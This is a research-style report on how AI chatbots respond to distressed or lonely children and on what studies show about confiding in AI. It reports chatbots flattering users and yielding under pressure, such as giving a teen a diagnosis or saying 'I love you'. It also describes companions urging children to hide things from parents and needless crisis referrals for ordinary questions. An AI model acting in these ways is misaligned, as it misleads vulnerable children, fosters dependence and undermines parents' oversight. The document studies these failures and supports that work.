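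The system still has to recognize a child's hint. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasoning that nine chatbots wrote before answering simulated teenagers. When clinicians had flagged a detail in the opening exchange, the reasoning treated it as a safety concern 69% of the time and mentioned it without connecting it to any risk another 30% of the time. Once the simulated teen had told the whole story, recognition rose to 89%. The girl in the cafeteria would be more likely to be asked the right question if she said outright what she meant.

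Recognizing a risk helped only a little by itself. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning didn't mention the risk, 58% when it mentioned the risk but didn't include a plan for everything the situation called for, and 14% when the plan was complete. Cases with an obvious risk may also have been easier to handle, so better planning may not explain the whole difference.

A chatbot with memory may ask a girl about the lunch table a week after she mentions it. That can feel considerate, but Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) warns that chatbots can recall details without recognizing which ones, taken together, should worry an adult. A child can also ask a chatbot to forget. A tester using a 13-year-old's account described signs of psychosis to ChatGPT for Teens, then claimed to have been joking. ChatGPT deleted the disclosures from its memory but still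 recommended talking to an adult.

### Why chatbots give way

People who rate replies during training often prefer the ones that agree with them, so training on their ratings makes an AI more likely to agree with its users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. If a girl writes that all her friends hate her, a sympathetic reply will probably please her, but it can easily treat her belief as true, whereas an aunt might ask what the friends did.

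One of the SAFE-Teen conversations shows how this happens. A simulated 16-year-old with nightmares about a relative who used to hit them asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether they had post-traumatic stress disorder. Claude replied that it couldn't diagnose anyone. The teen asked five more times and complained that the chatbot was sending them away. In its seventh reply, Claude told them that they likely had the disorder "or something very close to it", although they had given it little new information.

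Across the 18 chatbot setups that Mock and colleagues tested, the failure rate on mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points when users pushed back against a limit. The failure rate on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points when users turned down help from other people. A lonely child who doesn't want to tell anyone is therefore more likely to get a reply that lets her rely on the chatbot. Telling the chatbots that the user was a teenager and instructing them to put safety first and discourage dependence cut the increase for emotional dependence to 1.6 points, but the increase for diagnosis only to 9.9.

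In another conversation, a simulated 14-year-old who had talked to GPT-5.6 Luna every night for ten months asked it to say "I love you". The chatbot first explained that it had no feelings, then offered the words as pretend, and finally typed them with no explanation. When the teen asked it to mean them, it refused and apologized for blurring the line between pretend and real feelings. A child who wonders whether a device likes her back could come away from this conversation with very different answers.

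Safeguards can also weaken simply because a conversation gets long. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* notes that OpenAI has admitted this about its own safeguards. One likely reason is that the model bases each reply on everything that came before, so the company's instructions have less influence as the chat grows and comes to include the model's own earlier concessions. A worrying remark from forty messages ago can lose influence in the same way. Training mainly on short exchanges would make both problems worse.

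### What the tests found

Most published tests use adults or software posing as teenagers, because researchers can't responsibly send distressed children to a system that may respond badly.

For the 2025 assessment, Common Sense Media worked with psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab. They spent four months testing ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI (Llama 4). They used teen accounts where available, though not for Claude, whose terms require users to be adults. The tests covered 13 mental health conditions, using single questions and long conversations.

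All four chatbots generally handled explicit statements about suicide well in short exchanges but did worse when symptoms came out gradually. *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025) describes a tester who hinted at self-harm without naming it. ChatGPT suggested pharmacy products for the skin, although it had referred another tester who was more explicit to mental health resources. Claude was better than average at connecting clues across messages. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the assessment is now mainly useful for the kinds of mistakes it identified, several of which later tests found again.

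Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports 2026 results from KORA, a child-safety test that includes simulated users as young as 7. The models averaged 28% for handling mental health and 27% for discouraging one-sided attachment. These scores are out of date, as the newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.4. Models that more often suggested involving a trusted adult scored higher overall, while avoiding human-like behavior made almost no difference. The first result may be partly circular, because the test often counts suggesting an adult as a good answer.

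The Youth AI Safety Institute retested ChatGPT more recently, from July to September 2026, sending the same messages before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 201 of the 390 mental health messages called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. The table shows the replies to those 201 messages on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
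|---|---|---|
| Encouraged the teen to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teen to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of these: hotline, professional, general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Used urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Asked at least one question | Nearly all | 13% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six messages and could be chance, but the disappearance of questions could not. Without a question like "Are you safe right now?", a reply doesn't prompt the girl in the cafeteria to explain what she meant. For messages about depression, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. Replies were about half as long as before but harder to read. Their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade, a poor fit for a 13-year-old.

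The teen settings may not have caused these changes, because the Institute didn't name the model version and OpenAI may have updated the model between the two rounds. The clinicians still judged much of the advice sound. For example, ChatGPT refused to help hide signs of an eating disorder from a parent and repeatedly told the teen to see a pediatrician.

SAFE-Teen, published in November 2026, is the most recent of these tests. Twelve clinicians helped design it and wrote scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17. GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenagers in 32,555 conversations, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the replies against 22 safety criteria. The table gives overall failure rates for some of the models, calculated from the published counts.

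| Model | Without the teen instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24% | 17% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, at its highest reasoning setting | 29% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 14% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 61% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 35% |
| All 18 setups | 43% | 25% |

These failure rates are higher than they would be for a typical conversation, because a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario, including those where the teen kept pressing. Without the instruction, the failure rate was 20% in individual conversations where the teen accepted help and 24% in those where the teen declined it. Grading was also partly a matter of opinion, since the clinicians often disagreed. The researchers tested the models without the filters and parental alerts that companies add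 to their apps, so Google's chatbot for children under 13 could do better than Gemini did in these tests.

AI products that chatbot tests leave out also have problems. In July, Common Sense Media (2026) reported that the AI answers in Google Search repeatedly missed signs of children in crisis, and parents can't turn those answers off. Apps built for therapy are often no safer than ordinary chatbots, according to Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), which covers more than 3,100 exchanges with five such apps. Mock and colleagues cite an investigation in which AI companions on Character.AI encouraged accounts registered to children to hide relationships or medical decisions from their parents.

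All these tests focus on serious trouble, but a girl who had a bad day at school will rarely need a hotline. ChatGPT for Teens sometimes offers crisis resources unnecessarily. It gave one in reply to 27 of 30 messages about ADHD that the experts thought needed none. A child who keeps getting hotline numbers she doesn't need may stop reading them.

### The empathy gap

In 2024 Nomisha Kurian, then an education researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued that chatbots have an "empathy gap". A language model can produce caring sentences because it was trained on so many of them, but it doesn't understand the feelings behind a child's words. Children also phrase things in ways that are rare in its training text, and leave out what an adult would explain. Kurian thinks this is especially risky for children because they are more likely than adults to treat a chatbot as a confidant.

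The alternative explanation is that chatbots respond as if the user were an adult, and would respond better if told that she is a child. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes current safety training as aimed at a typical adult user. If this explanation is right, a company could fix much of the problem by giving the model the user's age.

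When KORA's testers told the models they were talking to a child, scores rose by 26 points on average, but by only 14 for psychological and emotional safety. In SAFE-Teen, the teen instruction cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%, and failures to respond properly to recent self-harm stayed close to 75%. So the instruction does a lot to stop a chatbot from acting like a girlfriend or best friend, but very little to help it understand what a user only implies, which is roughly where Kurian would expect it to fail.

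Parents miss hints too, so it would be useful to know how well people do on the SAFE-Teen messages, but nobody had parents or counselors answer them. The test also doesn't cover children under 13. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) presents a test for ages 7 to 11, which checks whether an answer suits a child's stage of development as well as whether it avoids harmful content.

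### Voice assistants and toys

Older voice assistants have only prepared replies to "I'm sad", so every child hears roughly the same kind words. A long conversation can't make those replies worse, but the assistant also can't respond to the details of what happened at lunch. In 2016 the psychologist Adam Miner and colleagues tested Siri, Google Now, Samsung's S Voice and Microsoft's Cortana with statements about mental health. Siri and Google Now gave a helpline number in reply to a plain statement about suicide, but none of the four gave one for "I am depressed".

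The best-known failure involved a dangerous challenge rather than sadness. In December 2021 a ten-year-old American girl asked Alexa for a challenge, and it read out a passage from the web describing a social media stunt that could have given her a severe electric shock. Her mother was in the room and intervened, shouting "No, Alexa, no!", which Kurian later used as the title of her article. Amazon said it had fixed the error.

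The Alexa case is weak evidence for an empathy gap in language models, because Alexa was reading out a search result. It does show what can happen when software finds text that matches a child's request without checking whether the text is safe for her. A language model may be less likely to make that mistake, but it can make up bad advice.

There seems to be no published test of how Alexa+, Gemini for Home or Siri AI answers a distressed child. The results for typed chatbots may not apply to voice assistants, and the Youth AI Safety Institute didn't test ChatGPT's Voice mode. An assistant that turns a girl's voice into text before interpreting it also loses the sound of her crying. A seven-year-old who can't type her troubles may well say them to the kitchen speaker, so this gap in the research affects the youngest girls most.

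Testers have examined AI toys mainly for unsuitable content. The consumer groups U.S. PIRG and Fairplay warned against the toys in late 2025 after tests in which some made sexually explicit remarks or posed safety hazards, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find AI Chatbots and Toys Unsafe for Children*. One of these toys was Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy. FoloToy then stopped selling the bear for a time, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models. A toy that can't keep sex out of a conversation with a small child is unlikely to respond reliably when she is sad, but this is a guess that needs testing.

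### What a good reply can do

A chatbot is available at two in the morning without an appointment. Common Sense Media advises teenagers not to use chatbots for emotional support at all, but acknowledges that teenagers like getting quick answers from something that feels private and doesn't judge them. A girl who is embarrassed that nobody sat with her may find it easier to type this to a chatbot than to tell her mother.

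Typing that she is sad can also help a girl find the words to tell an adult. In the conversation about nightmares, before Claude gave way, it drafted a few sentences the teenager could use to tell their therapist that they wanted to talk about the past but were worried about medication and family meetings. This was good advice that many adults wouldn't have thought of. An eight-year-old could use similar help to tell a teacher about lunch.

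Chatbots also direct children to other people. After the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, 94% of replies to the most serious messages encouraged the teen to talk to a trusted adult, and when ChatGPT named a hotline, the details were current. Some children in the Census also said a chatbot had told them where to find support. None of these tests followed a child after the conversation, so they don't show whether children sought that help.

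### How the companies responded

Meta and OpenAI objected to the 2025 assessment, while Anthropic and Google didn't respond to Klein's requests for comment. Meta said the testing took place before it introduced important updates for teenagers. OpenAI said the assessment didn't reflect safeguards such as local crisis hotlines, break reminders and alerts to parents. Its objection was fair about the alerts, because Common Sense Media had explicitly left them out of its evaluation.

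In the 2026 retest, testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. None of those parent accounts received an alert. Accounts with weeks of such messages produced four alerts over the whole test, two of them hours or days late. Break reminders appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 messages.

OpenAI disputed these findings as well, saying the testing didn't reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). OpenAI also told the Youth AI Safety Institute that alerts start only about three hours after a parent and teen link their accounts. Some test accounts had been linked for less time than that, so the lack of alerts from them proves little. Others had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts, but the Institute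 doesn't give the number of each. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help pages only after seeing a draft of the assessment, so parents who linked accounts before then had no way of knowing about it.

The Institute has a stake in the argument too, because it is part of a lobbying organization. But Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* discloses that its funders include makers of some of the products it tests, which gives it a reason to be careful about criticizing them. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing how often its alerts reach parents when a child writes something alarming, and how long the alerts take to arrive.

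## Does confiding in AI leave lonely children better or worse off?

Nobody yet knows whether confiding in AI leaves lonely girls aged 5 to 13 better or worse off. No published trial or long-term study of AI and loneliness appears to cover those ages. The evidence comes from surveys of teenagers and young adults, short experiments, and two studies that each lasted a year, one of adults and one of Character.AI users.

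### Three explanations

According to the displacement hypothesis, AI takes the place of people. A girl who tells a chatbot about lunch may not tell her mother, and while she is chatting she isn't at a neighbor's house. If this goes on for months, her friendships weaken and she becomes lonelier.

The selection hypothesis is that children are lonely first and turn to AI because it is available and answers them. If so, children who confide in AI would be lonelier than other children even if AI did them no harm.

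According to the supplement hypothesis, AI adds to a child's friendships. A girl might chat with it at bedtime, when her friends are asleep, or use it to practice what to say to a classmate. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts.

| Hypothesis | In a single survey | When researchers follow the same children | When researchers assign AI use at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Children who confide in AI are lonelier and see less of other people | AI use rises first, then loneliness | The AI group ends up lonelier |
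| Selection | Children who confide in AI are lonelier | Loneliness rises first, then AI use | No difference |
| Supplement | Children who confide in AI have as many friends as others | Time with people holds steady or grows | The AI group ends up no lonelier, or less lonely |

A girl might turn to a chatbot because she is lonely and then spend less time with other children as a result.

A single survey can't show whether confiding in AI makes children lonely or lonely children are more likely to confide in AI. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 children who use AI are lonely, and that AI has no effect on loneliness. At the Census rates, 45% for lonelier AI users and 31% for the others, 90 lonely children and 248 others would confide in it. Of those who confided, 27% would be lonely, compared with 17% of those who didn't. Loneliness would be 60% more common among the children who confided in AI, even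 though AI had made none of them lonely.

Older girls in the Girl Scouts' surveys were also lonelier and used AI more, so a comparison that ignored age would link loneliness to AI use even if neither affected the other.

### What surveys of young people found

The Jed Foundation's (2026) school survey of more than 5,500 students, conducted from October 2025 to April 2026, produced the most alarming results. Nearly three in five students had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely, and more than one in ten talked to it for companionship. Students who used AI in these ways, or for emotional support or advice on problems, tended to be lonelier and have poorer mental health. They also had "a greater history of suicidal thoughts and behaviors".

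The Jed Foundation's October release, *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026), took its headline from the suicide result. The link does not show that AI use causes suicidal thoughts, because a history of such thoughts may have begun before a student ever used a chatbot. The foundation's July summary does not give the size of the differences. All the students attended schools enrolled in the foundation's programs, which may attract schools already worried about their students.

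In the Girl Scouts survey, high school students were more likely to use AI overall, but middle school students (mostly 11 to 14) were more likely to use it when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. In the Census, by contrast, discussing feelings with AI became more common with age. Perhaps younger students more often want distraction from AI when they are sad, which the Census question didn't cover.

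Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion, and that they were lonelier than the rest. The researchers couldn't tell whether loneliness led to AI use, AI use affected people's social lives, or something else explained both.

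Their figures count against the idea that AI companions are mainly for people without friends. About 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, and 33% used AI as a companion. If both percentages describe everyone in the survey, at most 7 of those 33 percentage points can be people without such a friendship, so at least 79% of the companion users had one. The supplement hypothesis predicts this, although a person can have a close friend and still see less of her because of a chatbot.

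Other circumstances may matter more than AI. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026), an article in the New York outlet Fingerlakes1, covers an international study, probably the same one. The study found that young people's well-being had more to do with safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than with their online habits. An unsafe home can give a girl reason both to feel lonely and to confide in AI.

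Surgo Health (2026), a health research company, asked young people more about why they used AI. With the nonprofit Young Futures, it surveyed more than 1,300 Americans aged 13 to 24 and sorted the AI users into six groups. The "emotionally entangled superusers", 9% of the whole sample, turned to AI for connection when the people around them fell short. Another 10% also used AI heavily, but for learning and creative projects, and were optimistic about it. Mental health differed widely even among young people who used AI about equally often, so parents wouldn't learn much about a girl's mental health by counting her hours with a chatbot.

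Bullied young people were 3.6 times as likely as others to fall into the entangled group, according to MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*. Chatbot use seems unlikely to have caused much of the bullying, so the bullying probably came first, which favors selection as the explanation.

Surgo Health also worked with the Jed Foundation on a second report, about young people with mental health struggles, 12% of whom had used AI for support. The Jed Foundation's *AI can be a bridge to care* reports that 65% of those users turned to AI because they had nobody they trusted to confide in. That again suggests selection, but the sample is small. Even if all 1,300 respondents had reported struggles, 12% would be only about 160 people, and the margin of error on the 65% would be at least 7 points.

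Many of these young people felt better right after using AI, but their experience over time wasn't consistently good. Neutral or bad experiences were more common when AI replaced care than when it was one of several kinds of support. This fits the idea that young people are worse off when AI displaces other support, but those who have only AI to turn to are probably in worse circumstances to begin with.

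*Getting Closer*, a Spark & Stitch Institute survey of teenagers, found that its largest group, who used AI often but kept its role limited, had the strongest social lives. The teenagers who didn't use AI were the most isolated. They were also the poorest group, which may explain both their isolation and their lack of AI. As with the Jed Foundation's results, the survey can't show whether AI use caused these differences.

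### Following people for a year

The best evidence on whether loneliness or AI use comes first is about adults. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed people every four months for a year, so it could test whether lonelier people later used chatbots more and whether people who used chatbots more later became lonelier.

*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, with an average age of 40. Between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially in any four-month period, for conversation, company or advice on life decisions. Fewer than half of the participants (979) answered all four surveys.

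People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. But the isolation measure was a single question. When Folk and Dunn used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling less connected. The results therefore support the idea that lonely people turn to chatbots more strongly than the idea that chatbots make people lonelier. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

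Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, looked for displacement more directly. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and managed to survey 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, they also asked how much time people spent with others in person.

Heavier chatbot users spent less time with people, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The researchers measured both links in standard deviations, a unit for how widely people's answers spread around the average. One standard deviation more chatbot use went with 0.17 less time with people. One standard deviation more time with people went with about 0.14 more well-being. Multiplying the two gives the part of the lower well-being that displacement could explain:

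0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations

That is tiny. If 100 people were lined up by well-being, it would move someone in the middle back by less than one place.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that lower in-person contact mainly explains why heavy users were worse off, but their figures suggest that it accounts for only about a quarter of the link between heavier use and lower well-being. In-person contact accounted for 0.02 of the link, and 0.06 remained after they allowed for time with people, though that remainder wasn't statistically significant.

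The order of events is also unclear, because the second survey measured both chatbot use and time with people. Someone who moved to a new city in month eleven might see fewer people and talk to a chatbot more because of the move. Chatbot use at the first survey, by itself, had almost no link with well-being a year later (0.03, well within chance).

The study has stronger evidence that people come to see chatbots as companions through using them. Of the 331 people who still used chatbots at the second survey, 173 had described them in terms of companionship at the first survey and 217 did so a year later. People who used chatbots more at the start were also more likely to keep using them and to tell them more about themselves. If children behave similarly, a girl who starts out asking a chatbot about fractions may be telling it about her friends a year later.

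### What the experiments found

Experiments can rule out the possibility that a difference appears only because lonely people are more likely to seek out chatbots. If researchers randomly choose who talks to a chatbot, each group should have about the same number of lonely people, and any later difference between the groups is probably due to the chatbot.

Researchers at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that some students texted a randomly chosen first-year student, others chatted with an AI "friend" designed to be as supportive as possible, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness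 Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with the AI reduced loneliness no more than journaling did.

This result counts against the hope that a sympathetic chatbot can cure loneliness. It is also mildly reassuring, because students who chatted with one daily for two weeks ended up no worse off than those who wrote a sentence in a journal. The students who texted a person, though, had an advantage that lonely people usually lack, because someone had found them a willing partner who was also new on campus.

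*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a second trial, in which researchers assigned 183 people to spend 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. Overall, the companion made no difference to loneliness, social health or relationships with people. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which counts against the view that companions are inherently addictive.

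Trials of this size can miss a good deal. To have an 80% chance of noticing an effect, the effect has to be at least this large:

smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2 / n) standard deviations

Here n is the number of people in each group. With 183 people in two equal groups, the result is about 0.4. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large change in three weeks, but it would almost certainly have missed an effect as small as those Zhang and colleagues reported.

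Some research is more favorable to AI. Zhang and colleagues list work by De Freitas and colleagues, which they class as short-term research, among the studies suggesting that AI companions can reduce loneliness. A short-term benefit is compatible with the two trials above, because a person can feel less alone after a chat and be just as lonely at the end of the month. Surgo Health's respondents also often felt relief that didn't last.

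In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a longer randomized trial of four weeks, which is still a short time for a friendship to fade. Zhang and colleagues say it showed that AI can give a sense of companionship and support, but they criticize both the trial and De Freitas's work for paying too little attention to how people's use changes over time.

Selection has the most support. Lonelier adults later used chatbots more on both of Folk and Dunn's measures, and the young people in the Surgo survey often said they had nobody else. Displacement probably happens to some people, but the measured effects are small and could have other causes. The supplement hypothesis fits most young people with AI companions, since they also have friends. But neither trial showed that AI made people less lonely.

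### Would it be the same for a girl of 8 or 12?

These results could mislead in either direction when applied to children. An eight-year-old is still learning how to make up after a quarrel, which a 40-year-old already knows, and she learns it by quarreling with other children. If a chatbot that never quarrels takes up some of that time, she could lose practice as well as company, and a year-long study of adults wouldn't show that loss.

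On the other hand, an eight-year-old has less freedom to withdraw than an adult. She is at school with other children five days a week, and her parents decide when she has to put the tablet away. An adult who lives alone can spend every evening on Character.AI without anyone noticing.

Children may also respond more strongly because they more readily believe that a machine has a mind. In the 21-day trial, participants who wanted social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their interactions with people. If the same holds for children, the youngest girls could be affected most, but nobody knows whether they would be better or worse off.

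A twelve-year-old is closer to the students in the Canadian trial. She probably has classmates she could text and expects friends to keep her secrets, so a chatbot is a more realistic alternative to a friend for her than for a younger girl. But she is still six years younger than a typical first-year student, and no one has tested whether texting a randomly chosen classmate would help her or embarrass her.

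These studies also looked at chatbots and AI companions, not kitchen speakers. A girl who asks Alexa for a song when she is sad may not lose any time with people, particularly if a sibling is in the room.

Researchers could fairly test how chatbots affect lonely children without giving one to any child who wouldn't otherwise get one. They could recruit families who already plan to give a child a supervised chatbot, and randomly assign some to start now and others to wait three months. Before and after the three months, they could ask the children about loneliness and the parents about visits with friends. The main obstacle is that detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would require about 1,570 children in each group, or more than 3,100 in all.

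### The case for warning children off

Clinicians who warn against AI companionship worry mainly that comfort from a machine can stop a child from seeking help from a person, even if it doesn't make her lonelier. Laura Erickson-Schroth, the Jed Foundation's chief medical officer, says in the Surgo Health release that general-purpose AI tools "often serve as endpoints rather than pathways to support". A girl who feels slightly better after typing to a chatbot has less reason to talk to her mother, who may then never learn that anything was wrong.

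The two Stanford researchers behind the Character.AI study, who are not clinicians, suggest why the comfort might not last. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, Zhang compares AI companionship to a "social snack", which eases loneliness without meeting the need behind it. People usually benefit from telling a friend about themselves, partly because the friend confides something in return. A chatbot has nothing of its own to confide, and companies design companions to keep the conversation going. A lonely user could therefore keep coming back, see less of other people and become lonelier.

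At a Jed Foundation briefing on Capitol Hill in July 2026, Stephanie Haridopolos of the US Surgeon General's office called for urgent action to protect children online. She cited the office's recent warning on screen use, which also covers children's conversations with chatbots.

The studies of adults give this case only modest support, but children warrant more caution than those small effects suggest. An adult can delete a companion that she finds is bad for her, but a seven-year-old may not realize that it is harming her, and years could pass before anyone noticed that she hadn't learned how to make friends.

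### The case for children who have nobody else

Researchers who see a benefit focus on children whose mothers won't talk about feelings or who can't get an appointment with a counselor. Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026) argues that AI tools are especially important for struggling young people who face barriers to care. In the Surgo survey, young people were two to three times as likely to have used AI for their mental health if their caregivers hadn't supported them when they asked for help, or if they didn't know they could get professional help.

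Warnings that AI will displace human support don't fit these children, because they have little of it to lose. Telling such a girl to talk to a trusted adult is good advice only if she has one. The Jed Foundation warns about AI but also argues that it could help more young people find care if it connected them with real human support.

How far this argument applies to the girls in the Girl Scouts survey depends on what they would do without AI. Many of the 43% who would turn to it if a parent seemed too busy have parents who will be free a few minutes later, and a chatbot could easily displace a conversation with them. Girls whose parents never have time to talk are in a different position, and the published results don't show how many of the 43% they make up.

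There is little evidence that a chatbot relieves a lonely girl's loneliness. In the Canadian trial, it worked about as well as writing one sentence a day in a journal. Unlike a journal, a chatbot can ask her what happened at lunch or suggest a teacher she might talk to, but researchers have yet to test whether either of those helps a lonely ten-year-old.

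## Does the Girl Scouts' advice to parents have evidence behind it?

The May release from Girl Scouts of the USA gives parents five pieces of advice:

- Keep talking. Ask a girl how she uses AI, what she likes about it and when she turns to it for help.
- Present AI as a tool and not a trusted friend. Tell her that it can feel personal but has no real emotions or accountability, and that people matter most for advice and support.
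- Teach her early to check AI's answers, by looking things up and spotting bias together.
- Balance AI with friendships, family time and in-person activities.
- Learn alongside her by exploring the tools together.

The organization cites no research for any of this advice. Researchers have come closest to testing the second piece, by telling children that a robot has no feelings and then asking what they thought of the robot.

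### A tool, not a trusted friend

*Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9 each spent about 12 minutes with the humanoid robot Nao. The robot asked about their favorite color, acted out sports for them to guess, told a story and danced. An adult sitting beside the child interrupted 14 times. The adult told half of the children, chosen at random, ordinary facts, such as that fairy tales often feature dragons. The adult told the other half what Nao lacked, saying that it had no favorite color, couldn't think for itself and "doesn't feel anything". The robot said the same things to both groups.

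| Average rating from 1 to 5 | Heard ordinary facts | Heard what Nao lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| Nao can think, choose and have feelings | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| Nao is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| I trust Nao | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| I feel close to Nao | 3.89 | 3.75 |

The trust questions included whether Nao could keep a secret, and the closeness questions included "Nao is a friend". So the explanations made Nao somewhat less trusted but hardly less of a friend. The difference in closeness could easily be chance, but the study was small, and given the spread of the answers, the true drop could be anywhere from nothing to almost 0.4 points, which would be a modest effect.

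What the adult explains seems to matter. In earlier experiments, researchers told children how a robot worked or let them see someone program it, and the children still believed that it had feelings. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that this is because a child can know a robot is a machine and still think it has a mind. Van Straten, Peter and Kühne later let some of 168 children aged 7 to 10 see that a person was controlling the robot Nao. Those children found it less humanlike, but they trusted it as much and felt as close to it as the others did. A mother who explains that Alexa is a computer may therefore achieve less than one who explains that Alexa doesn't care who is talking to it. The Girl Scouts' advice to mention emotions is more promising than advice to explain only that the device is a machine.

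Who gives the explanation may also matter. In *Transparent robots* (2023), 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot that either described its own lack of human abilities or didn't. Children who heard the description trusted the robot less and also felt less close to it. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the speaker may not account for the different results, but a parent's explanation may work less well if the device never says the same.

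According to the University of Amsterdam (2021), van Straten concluded that children may see robots as potential friends regardless of what they know about the technology. She considers this good news, because children might then benefit from such a bond without anyone deceiving them. The finding is less welcome for parents who hope that explaining the technology will stop a child from seeing a robot as a friend.

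All these children met a robot once and answered questions soon afterward. The researchers had reason to expect explanations to work at 8 or 9, since children around that age get better at telling what is real in the media. A five-year-old might understand much less of the explanation, or forget it by the next day.

### Reminders from the chatbot

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested something closer to a girl's conversation about lunch. They had 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15 read two short chats about a student whose group had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot said it cared and would always listen. In the other, it mentioned that AI doesn't experience feelings and talked about what students in general find upsetting.

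The children rated the warm chatbot higher for emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83 out of 5) and trust (3.95 against 3.64). Kim and colleagues report no significant difference in helpfulness, which would mean that a chatbot can be honest about its lack of feelings without seeming less helpful. But helpfulness ratings averaged 4.29 for the warm chatbot and 3.88 for the cooler one, a wider gap than for trust, so the cooler chatbot may well have seemed less helpful too. The chats also differed in far more than the reminder, so a fairer test would add the same reminder to the warm chat.

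Among the children who stated a preference, 67% chose the warm chatbot, 14% chose the cooler one, and the rest liked both equally. Of the parents, 53% also preferred the warm one. Children who preferred the warm chatbot had poorer family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the cooler one. Girls who most want to hear that somebody cares may therefore be the most disappointed to learn that the chatbot doesn't.

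The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo think such reminders could do harm. They published their argument in February 2026, and UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes it. People in relationships with chatbots generally know they are talking to software and become attached anyway. Telling an isolated person that their only source of support isn't human could make them feel more alone. In the worst case, the researchers warn, it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

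This was an opinion paper, not an experiment, and part of its argument is open to question. Campos-Castillo says that people confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge or tease them. But *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which people revealed more when they believed the chatbot was a person. Study participants may behave differently from people who seek out a chatbot for company, so both claims could be true of different people.

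The warning about timing is sensible even though no trial has tested it. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to do less harm in calmer conversations. A father can explain over breakfast that a chatbot has no feelings, instead of waiting until he finds his daughter crying over one.

The evidence supports this advice as a way to make children trust a machine somewhat less. The evidence that it stops them from seeing the machine as a friend is much weaker, and none of these experiments measured whether children talked to a person about their problems instead.

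### Teaching girls to check

Most girls in the survey said it was easy to tell whether AI's information was real, though fewer than half had received any guidance on how to judge it. Lessons can make children more aware of AI's mistakes, but they don't reliably make AI seem less human or less like a friend.

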